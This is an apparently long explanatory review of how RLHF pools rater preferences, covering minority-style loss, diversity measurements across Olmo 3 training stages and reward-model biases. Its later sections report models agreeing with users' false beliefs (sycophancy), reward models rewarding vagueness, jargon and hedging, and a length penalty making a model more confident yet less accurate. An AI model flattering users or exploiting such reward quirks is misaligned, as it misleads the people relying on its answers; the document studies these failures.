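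The researchers tested this on film reviews and on school-level maths problems. In the maths test, most simulated raters cared mainly about brevity, while the minority mainly wanted the assistant to teach by asking guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score for each method.

| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
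| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths, so sharing closed part of the gap for very small groups. On maths, sharing did worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because separate reward models then had enough data and the common layer became a constraint. MaxMin-RLHF also scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

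These tests favour sharing, because the researchers gave the two groups a common trait, which was brevity for the reviews and correctness for the maths. They also assumed that the company knows which group each rater belongs to. The weights can't be negative, so a group that wants long answers can't use a brevity trait in reverse. It would need a separate trait, which training would have to learn mostly from that group's few votes. A minority with tastes directly opposed to the majority's would probably gain the least.

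Deciding which group is worst off is a more basic difficulty. As Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge, comparisons determine a group's scores only up to a constant. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves every predicted vote unchanged but may make a different group come last. The researchers restrict the form of the reward model to make the calculation well defined, but this does not show that a score of 0.6 means the same level of satisfaction in both groups.

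### Keeping disagreement visible

A company may at least want to know which styles divide people. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, predicts a spread of scores for each answer in place of a single score. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

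where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the score range into steps and predicts a probability for each. Both versions train on ordinary pooled votes and don't need raters' names.

Comparing a single pair of answers can't determine the spread of raters' preferences. If 80% of raters choose small talk, the two answers' means could differ by 0.84 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or by 8.4 with a standard deviation of 10. Comparisons with other answers narrow down the spread, because a divisive answer loses to weak rivals and beats strong ones more often than a less divisive answer with the same mean would.

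Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They calculated how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained; the rest came from hidden differences between judgements. With the first version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness votes, 77% for the harmlessness votes and 53% for the two mixed together. The lower figure for the mixed votes shows that the method detected the conflict, even though the votes were not labelled by type.

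They then ranked answers by the lowest 1% of the predicted distribution, to avoid answers that scored well by one standard and terribly by the other. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed votes scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. With the stepped version and the cautious ranking, that rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

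The same caution would count against small talk, because some people strongly dislike it. It would also count against a terse style that 20 people love and 80 dislike, so it is likely to favour inoffensive answers over minority styles. A wide spread may come from lasting differences in taste, careless votes or different readings of the instructions. And if the 20 opponents of small talk always vote against it, their votes are identical whether they lose 1 or 10, so this method can't recover how strongly they dislike it either.

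### Raters who exaggerate

Raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings under the Borda count, and asking how strongly they feel also lets them gain by exaggerating. Suppose the 80 would honestly rate small talk at 10 and the plain style at 9, while the 20 would rate them at 0 and 10. Small talk averages 8.0 and the plain style 9.2, so the plain style wins. If the 80 realise this, they can make small talk win by rating the plain style at 0, which lowers its average to 2. When everyone uses only the ends of the scale, the average ratings just reproduce the 80/20 vote.

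MaxMin-RLHF might reward exaggeration too. A group whose members always vote against the current style, even when they hardly mind it, will have more extreme fitted scores and could be mistaken for the worst-off group. In a simple vote between two styles, a rater has no reason to lie. A company gives up this advantage when it starts to count intensity.

The argument comes from voting theory, and none of these studies tested whether real raters exaggerate.

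### Average welfare, the worst-off or proportional shares

With the honest ratings above, three possible defaults give these results:

| Default | Each of the 80 | Each of the 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk in every answer | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Small talk in 80% of answers | 9.8 | 2 | 8.2 |
| No small talk | 9 | 10 | 9.2 |

Proportional shares do little for the 20. Average welfare and the worst-off rule both favour the plain style, but they would give different results if the 20 minded small talk only slightly and rated it 8. Small talk would then have the higher average, 9.6 against 9.2, but the worst-off rule would still favour the plain style, whose lowest rating is 9. Under that rule, the 80 would have to give up small talk, which they enjoy, to spare the 20 a small annoyance.

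A company can choose a position between the two rules. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard welfare formula that adds up u^ρ/ρ over people, where u is each person's welfare. At ρ = 1 it is equivalent to the average, and as ρ falls it gives more weight to people with low welfare, until only the worst-off matter. With the milder ratings, small talk wins until ρ drops to between −8 and −9. The paper applies the formula to deciding whose preferences to ask about when a company can afford few human labels and AI predicts the rest. It is also useful for choosing a default, because setting ρ makes the company state how much of the majority's enjoyment it would give up for the minority.

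For most matters of style, average welfare seems the better starting point, provided the company can find out about severe losses. The worst-off rule makes more sense when a style would leave some people unable to use the assistant, for example because they can't follow its replies. Applied strictly, the rule lets a tiny group with extreme tastes set everyone's default, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If one user in a thousand could bear only hostile replies, few people would think the other 999 should get them too.

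Under any of these aims, a single model that knows nothing about the user has to open its answer in some way, and either the 80 or the 20 will like it less. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the raters' votes, then showing users several drafts or using the model closest to their stated preference. A company could go further and fit a model to each user if it had enough of their choices to learn from.

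The default also matters less when users can easily change it. The people who hate small talk have the strongest reason to tell the assistant to stop. If it reliably does, they lose 10 on the first answer and nothing after that, and the case for a plainer default for everyone else becomes much weaker.

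## How much variety trained models lose

If optimisation concentrates a model on its highest-scoring answers, its replies to the same request should become more alike. Researchers have measured this loss of diversity in many models, and critics of RLHF cite it as evidence that minority styles are disappearing. But the usual measures mainly capture the content of answers more than their style, and some of the largest losses occur before preference training begins.

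### Measuring wording, meaning and the number of distinct answers

Researchers usually measure variety by sending a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) does this in several ways.

Their measure of wording counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a set of answers. It divides that count by the number expected if the model had drawn the sequences at random, so that answers don't score higher just for being long. This correction is sensible, but it discards length, one of the main features of style. A model that opens every answer with a compliment and closes it with a bulleted list can still score well if the words in between vary.

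Their measure of meaning uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists: 1 means they point the same way, and values near 0 mean the texts have little in common. The measure is then

meaning diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. It is calculated by dividing the similarity table by the number of answers, taking the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues, and exponentiating that entropy. For sixteen answers, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 16 if they are unrelated.

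*Creative Priming* (2026), a paper on training models to be more original, warns that embeddings register changes in style as well as content. But if the content stays the same, even a large change in style may barely affect the embeddings. Suppose a model always gives the same advice, in a long style 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time, and the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Its meaning diversity is about 0.03 and its effective number of answers is about 1.15. If training erased the short style completely, these would fall only to 0 and 1.

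### The early finding on summaries

Much of the concern goes back to *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), in which Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text, some only by imitating good examples and others with RLHF as well. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLHF made the summaries less varied in both wording and meaning.

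The result was narrower than its reputation suggests. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) points out that Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety when the models followed general instructions, which is much closer to what a chat assistant does. For summaries, variety fell both across prompts and among repeated answers to one prompt. The loss across prompts suggests more about style, because a model that writes everything in one manner will produce similar text even about different subjects.

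### Thirteen stages of Olmo 3

Kirk and colleagues compared a few versions of their models, while Karouzos and colleagues tracked variety through every stage of training Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions and the training data. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values, and collected 16 answers to each prompt.

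All the versions started from the same base model. The Think line learned to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line learned to answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with rewards that a program can largely check. The six RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. The table shows the average change in meaning diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level.

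| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss in both lines came before preference training. The Think line trained on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrow source caused the steep early drop. The Instruct line supports this explanation. It started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and regained some by training on examples from a wider range of sources, so its 38% loss is a net figure.

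A further test ruled out reasoning before answering as the cause of the lost variety. When the researchers made the Think models answer directly, the models' answers remained just as alike, and accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on tasks with checkable answers.

Imitation can therefore remove a style before anyone votes on it. If the examples contain hardly any terse answers, preference training starts from a reference model that hardly ever gives one, and the amplification formula multiplies that small starting share. To protect terse answers, a company would have to check its example answers as well as its votes.

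On the Instruct line, preference training with DPO still removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, more than a third. Olmo's developers built many of the preference pairs by pairing a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and for the Instruct line they added pairs judged by GPT models, so this was not a case of a human majority outvoting a minority. The study shows that DPO can narrow a model's output, but it can't show how much narrowing comes from pooling people with different tastes.

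Across all the tasks, the trained models mostly kept or increased their variety of wording while expressing fewer distinct ideas. On a story-writing task, for example, the Think line's wording diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its meaning diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of distinct stories among 16 dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6.

Average meaning diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. In the earlier example, losing a 20% style entirely lowered this measure by only 0.03. So most of a 0.20 drop must have another cause, unless the lost styles also differed in content.

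### Whether the lost answers were worth keeping

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only, on six tasks where a program could check them. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained after they removed wrong answers. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics and less than 10% on one of the two coding tests. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but were less accurate, solving 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

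Shypula and colleagues count an answer towards variety only to the extent that it is good. They tested models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. By this standard, preference-tuned models produced more variety than base models or models trained only by imitation. The preference-tuned models' working programs were more repetitive than those of the imitation-trained models, but there were so many more of them that total variety was still higher.

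They set a low standard for a good program, which only had to run without errors and return something. For stories, a language model judged both quality and similarity. Even so, they are right that raw variety makes base models look better than they are. A base model that occasionally gives a two-sentence answer because it has lost track of the prompt is not serving people who like short answers. A fair count of lost styles should include only those that the earlier model could produce competently.

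### Likeness across companies

Switching to another assistant helps users who dislike one assistant's manner only if the new one writes differently. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent 100 open-ended requests from real conversations to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

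Some of the overlaps were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and less often to a weaver.

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of randomly paired answers, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these pairs answer different questions, so they are bound to look different. They instead compared pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, using a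 sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but the effect is much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a few hundred human writers might also favour that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

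*Artificial Hivemind* is weak evidence about the effect of preference training because it compares finished models with one another, not with their earlier versions. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from shared training data, preference training or models learning from each other's output. The paper also provides little evidence about interaction style, since two companies' assistants could both compare time to a river and still differ in response length, warmth and directness.

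### Reward models where raters disagree

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs. They then checked how well scores from reward models and other language models matched the average human rating. The match was clearly worse for answers people disagreed about and for answers of similar average quality. The researchers argue that reward models give different scores to answers people like equally, and that training therefore favours one of them for no good reason.

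Part of the drop is probably a statistical effect, because correlations fall when the things being compared differ less. Suppose a reward model's errors are as large as the real differences between the answers' average ratings, which gives a correlation of 0.71. If we keep only answers whose average ratings are half as spread out, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the model's errors are no larger than before. Choosing answers of similar quality reduces the spread directly. Choosing disputed answers often reduces it too, because an answer that divides people on a five-point scale tends to average near the middle.

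A reward model can have high overall accuracy, or match the average rating well, and still be wrong about a minority. With the 25 judgements per item, a researcher could run a better test by checking whether the model's scores are consistently closer to the larger group's judgements than to the smaller group's.

### Models that are too varied

Imitation does not always narrow a model. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model's variety with that of the people it is supposed to represent, using the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

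R = (chance that two of the model's answers match) / (chance that two people's answers match)

A ratio of 1 means the right amount of variety, a higher ratio means too little, and a lower ratio means too much. For longer texts, a measure of similarity replaces exact matches.

One study tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families, using a ratio that is above 1 when a model's answers vary less than people's and below 1 when they vary more. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did. After further training on enough human answers, all four models moved close to 1 on the surveys, and on the programming problems the ratios moved towards 1 from both above and below.

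Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model that has learned a population's answers well enough must have close to the right amount of variety. The chance that two answers match differs between the population and the model by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the population to the model. This suggests that the narrow examples behind Olmo's Think line reflect a choice of data, not an unavoidable result of imitation. Training on a varied population's answers should preserve variety, at least if the company has plenty of answers.

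But a model can have the right amount of variety and still use each style in the wrong proportion. Suppose 80% of people write long answers and 20% write short ones. Two people chosen at random match in style with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always writes long answers has a ratio of 1/0.68, or 1.47, and one that uses each style half the time has a ratio of 0.74. A model that writes short answers 80% of the time and long ones 20% of the time has a ratio of 1, even though its proportions are the reverse of people's.

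### A collapse that has nothing to do with disagreement

Preference training can also destroy variety through a fault in the method. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. The model learned to identify the best response in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when it generated text, it repeated the meaningless fragment "textt" in almost every sample.

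The collapse happened because the training method, like the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the differences between answers' scores, so it barely penalizes a change that lowers the scores of good and bad answers equally. During training, the model's internal state drifted in the same direction for every prompt and answer. This drift barely affected the ranking but steadily raised the probability of one fragment until the model produced nothing else. When the researchers added the same drift to an untrained copy of the model, the copy collapsed too, but random shifts of the same size did not cause a collapse.

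With this method, 14 of 17 base models collapsed within six times the standard amount of training. Models trained with ordinary DPO did not collapse even at three times that amount, though they showed a milder form of the drift. Two Llama models did collapse when all their weights were trained for that long with SimPO, a related method that does not use a reference model.

This failure can't explain the uniform manner of commercial assistants, because nobody would release a chatbot that answers every question with "textt". But it does show that repetitive output after preference training doesn't prove a minority was suppressed, since the driving lists were ranked by physical harm and involved no groups of raters who could disagree.

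### From lost variety to lost styles

Diversity loss does not reliably show that styles have been erased, because variety in content and variety in manner can change independently. A model asked to name a cat may suggest a different name each time but always open with a compliment and close with a question. The usual measures would record plenty of variety, even though a user who wants only the name would never get just that. A model asked for the boiling point of water might give the same figure tersely, warmly or in a formatted table. The measures would then record almost no variety, even though every user's style is available.

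Low variety can also be right for everyone. If one explanation of a concept is clearer than the rest, a model can give it every time without failing anybody. Repeated answers to one prompt don't show whether this is the case or whether some users would have preferred another explanation. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for opinions, where they can detect that a model's answers have narrowed but not which perspectives were lost.

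Comparing repeated answers to the same prompt also misses any adjustment to the user. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) compared replies to people writing in different varieties of English with replies to people writing equally informal standard English. After DPO, the replies to the other varieties were less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons. A model like this might answer each prompt in one style almost every time and still use different styles with different people. Those people may not want the style they get. Speakers of African American English often rated dialect chatbots below standard ones.

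### Measuring the spread of style directly

A direct test would measure how widely tone, length or directness varies before and after preference training. The closest study uses fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took more than 3,000 human stories, most from *The New Yorker*, cut them off partway through, and had versions of a larger Olmo model from four stages of training continue them. They compared the results using embeddings trained to capture style rather than content.

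For the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied six times as much from story to story as the human writers' did. After supervised fine-tuning it varied 0.84 times as much, and after DPO 0.49 times. Most of the drop again came before preference training, but part of the drop may have come from a change of format. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the later versions received it inside a chat prompt with instructions. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which chat formatting alone reduced variety. The base model's continuations were also rather strange, with sentences averaging about 40 words, so some of its variety was not usable style.

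The pattern changes when the story is held fixed. Among five continuations of the same opening, the variance in style fell to 83% of the base model's level after supervised fine-tuning, then to around 40% after DPO and the final stage of reinforcement learning. The change of format can't explain the larger second drop, because the versions after the base model all received the same instructions. This is the best evidence that preference training itself can narrow style.

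The models were also told to keep each story's tone, style and voice, so their styles should have varied from story to story about as much as the originals did. But their continuations of *New Yorker* stories, workshop stories and amateur stories from a public website were nearly indistinguishable in style. Simple counts, such as how often a writer uses commas, also varied less for six of the seven features tested, although the loss was smaller, with variance at 0.73 times the human level.

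This result doesn't yet show that training on pooled preferences erases minority styles, for two reasons. First, the loss might be smaller when an assistant answers practical questions, which leave less room for style than stories do. Second, if the larger Olmo model's preference pairs were built like those of the smaller ones, other models supplied most of the judgements and no human majority was involved. Also, in checks on finished models from three other families, style was lost less consistently than emotional intensity.

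No comparable measurement seems to exist for ordinary assistant replies. Studies that track style usually report averages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) found that training against one reward model made replies substantially longer, while another made them slightly shorter. A higher average could mean that every reply got a little longer or that the short ones disappeared, and only the second would clearly harm people who want short replies. *Creative Priming* came close to measuring how much replies vary. It collected 64 replies to each prompt and recorded their length, sentence length and formatting, but averaged each feature over the 64.

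The missing study would not be expensive, because Olmo's intermediate versions are public. A researcher could send each version a few hundred everyday requests many times, discard the incompetent replies, and count how many of the rest are under 50 words, free of headings or openly critical. If the share of short replies fell from 20% to 1% at the preference stage, that would be direct evidence of default collapse. To link the collapse to pooling, the researcher would also have to train two copies of the same model, one on votes from people who agree about style and one on votes from people who don't, and compare how much variety each copy loses.

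## Style habits that no group of users asked for

In the 80/20 example, most raters wanted the style that takes over. Chat models may also have habits that no group of raters wanted. If a reward model mistakenly scores vague answers higher, optimisation will spread vagueness as readily as it spreads a popular style. People who dislike the vagueness would have a fair complaint, but most users would share it.

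### Five features tested one at a time

Testing whether people want a style feature requires pairs of answers that differ in that feature and little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote was taken as the human preference. Four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used public collection of preference data, scored the same pairs.

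Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so people mildly disliked what the reward models favoured. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

Some of that conflict is noise in the human verdicts. Suppose all raters share the same tastes but choose against them 20% of the time, the error rate that would explain the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A panel of three would then give the wrong verdict about 10% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would contradict the panel that often. The reward models contradicted people on 12.6% of pairs for lists, which is close to this minimum, and on more than 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than guessing.

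The average therefore covers two different situations. The reward models and the human panels both chose the list version in about nine pairs out of ten. Panels of three would do that if roughly 80% of individual judgements favoured lists, so lists look much like the 80/20 example, in which optimisation can make a real majority taste nearly universal. Jargon and vagueness look like artefacts, meaning that the reward models score them higher but most people don't prefer them.

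The preference for jargon may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. When only one answer was formatted as a list, it won 65.5% of the time. Jargon may have won because it tended to appear in answers that were better for other reasons, and a reward model trained on those votes can't easily separate jargon from those other reasons.

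These results show that most people did not want the jargon, not that nobody did. A specialist may well prefer technical terms, but taking the majority of three judgments hides such people, and each participant judged at most three pairs per feature, too few to identify a stable group. The reward models' choices also show only which answer scored higher, not by how much. When two answers have the same content, a lead of 0.01 points decides the pair just as a lead of 2 does, but only the larger lead would change the chat model much.

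### Adding counterexamples

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs from existing ones in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer and kept the original winner. They then trained the models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena.

Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Accuracy on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

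The increases occurred because the answer with the feature loses in every new pair, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. This helps when the reward model overrates the feature, but its preference for lists already matched people's. The researchers had treated a majority preference as an error, so correcting it moved the reward model away from what people wanted.

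### Lists, bold type and emojis in 2024

*From Lists to Emojis*, an earlier study by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), showed that a small amount of data can create a formatting habit. It also found that human raters and GPT-4 both favoured longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and that GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but the human raters did not. When two answers differed only in formatting, GPT-4 Turbo chose the one with bold type 89.5% of the time and the one with emojis 87% of the time.

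The researchers then removed every answer containing lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the list version of an answer higher 51% of the time. When they added about 500 pairs, 0.7% of the data, that favoured a list over the same answer without one, that figure rose to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs favouring bold type raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

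These few pairs had such a large effect because no other votes in the data concerned lists. In a real dataset, a few hundred votes from one contractor, or from one model acting as a judge, could likewise set the default for a feature that few other votes concern. Pooling would then favour a style that only a tiny minority of users, or none, wanted.

Training a chat model with DPO on preference labels from these reward models increased its already high use of lists and bold type, even when the reward model was trained on the data without formatted answers.

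### Reward models in 2026

By 2026, some of the best public reward models penalised long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five leading public models on school mathematics problems, each with a short correct solution, a padded correct solution and a wrong one. An older reward model rewarded padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the bias towards length, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. These newer models could disadvantage people who like long explanations.

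Other habits persist. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward models otherwise got right, the models favored that answer 24% to 63% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Any group of users is unlikely to have asked for prose that resembles a particular version of Qwen, but this bias could still give a chat model a recognisable style.

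Their remedy is to find the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates, for example, padded answers from concise ones, and remove it. This reduced the length and uncertainty biases but did not work for sycophancy, because the sycophancy direction also carried useful information about when the user was right.

Removing one habit can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend checking the trained chat model's length, confidence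 and sycophancy together, because a reward model can pass a fixed test and still give the chat model new habits.

Language models used as judges can also introduce habits, and they supplied many of the comparisons used to train models such as Olmo 3. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of these judges answers with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

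The human figure of 57% is much lower than the roughly 90% of panels that preferred lists in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Taking the majority of three votes exaggerates a preference, and Markdown includes more than lists. With 30 pairs, the 57% also has a margin of error of well over 10 points. Both studies indicate that people don't dislike formatting, but the size of the majority that prefers it is still quite uncertain.

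### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general source of uniformity. They argue that raters favour text that is familiar and easy to process, as psychologists have found in other settings, and call this typicality bias. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α·ln π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α measures how much raters also reward text that the reference model finds probable. (A noise term that doesn't affect the result is left out.) Putting this into the RLHF objective gives the optimal model

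π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β),  γ = 1 + α/β

If two answers are equally useful, ordinary RLHF keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model. With typicality bias, training raises those odds to a power γ > 1, so the rarer answer becomes rarer even if no rater prefers the more common answer's style as such.

The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores in HelpSteer, a human-rated dataset. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score, and α was 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure probability. In four other datasets, some labelled by AI, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

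The effect on a chat model is hard to judge from the formula alone. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and an answer that the reference model gives 20% of the time would almost disappear. But the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the measured α therefore has to be divided by 100, which lowers γ to 1.06 and leaves the rarer answer with a 19% share. Typicality bias could still matter for a style whose wording is consistently less predictable. If the style's average log-probability is lower by 0.3 per token, the bias alone cuts its odds by a factor of about 5.5 at the same β.

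It is also unclear whether this is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is often predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Its experiments, which used language models as judges, found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly increases its preference for predictable writing. Human raters may differ. If people sincerely like familiar phrasing, the preference for typical text is a majority taste, and better data would confirm it.

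Zhang, Yu and colleagues also offer a workaround that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, each with its probability, and picks one or draws one at random. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%. The idea is that a model that keeps giving its most likely joke will give its most likely distribution when asked for a distribution of jokes, and that distribution can contain many jokes. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, though smaller models lost some quality.

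The probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does about as well as asking for all the answers in a list, or slightly worse. The tests measured variety in plots, jokes and facts, so they don't show whether five drafts would include a blunt or terse one.

### How a slight tilt towards agreement grows

Sycophancy is the best-analysed case of a small bias in ratings becoming a large one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider requests in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct it. At the optimum, written with β as the weight of the KL penalty:

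new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

Both averages are over answers from the reference model. Suppose that model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. If all agreeing answers earn one score and all corrections earn another, the agreeing answers score 0.20 points higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal model agrees 65% of the time.

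Agreement can increase even when corrections score higher on average, because the exponential heavily weights the best answers. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of the agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 1% score +1. The optimal model would then agree about 98% of the time, almost always with one of those few high-scoring answers. The same formula holds for any feature an answer either has or lacks, so a few high-scoring answers with bullet points could make bullet points more common.

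To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. They then had a chat model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

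Their proposed correction lowers the score of agreeing answers by a penalty just large enough to keep agreement at the reference model's level. In the 55% example, the penalty would be 0.20 points. They prove that this changes the optimal model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A company could cap bullet points the same way, and they would be easier to detect, but it would first have to decide that the reference model used the right number of them.

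### Telling taste from artefact

If most users really want lists, collecting better preference data will only confirm it, so the minority needs a different way of combining preferences or a model that takes the individual user into account. If the reward model scores vague answers too highly by mistake, the natural remedy is better data and a better reward model, which would help both the majority and the minority. A new way of combining preferences may repeat the mistake if it uses the same misleading data, and a personalised model may inherit it for everyone.

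Ordinary votes can't easily show which case applies. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, says that the influence of style is "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference". Some visitors may judge by length or formatting without reading both answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set of Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they chose and had at least as much formatting. This usefully checks whether a reward model can ever favour the shorter answer, but in many of those pairs the shorter answer may simply have been better.

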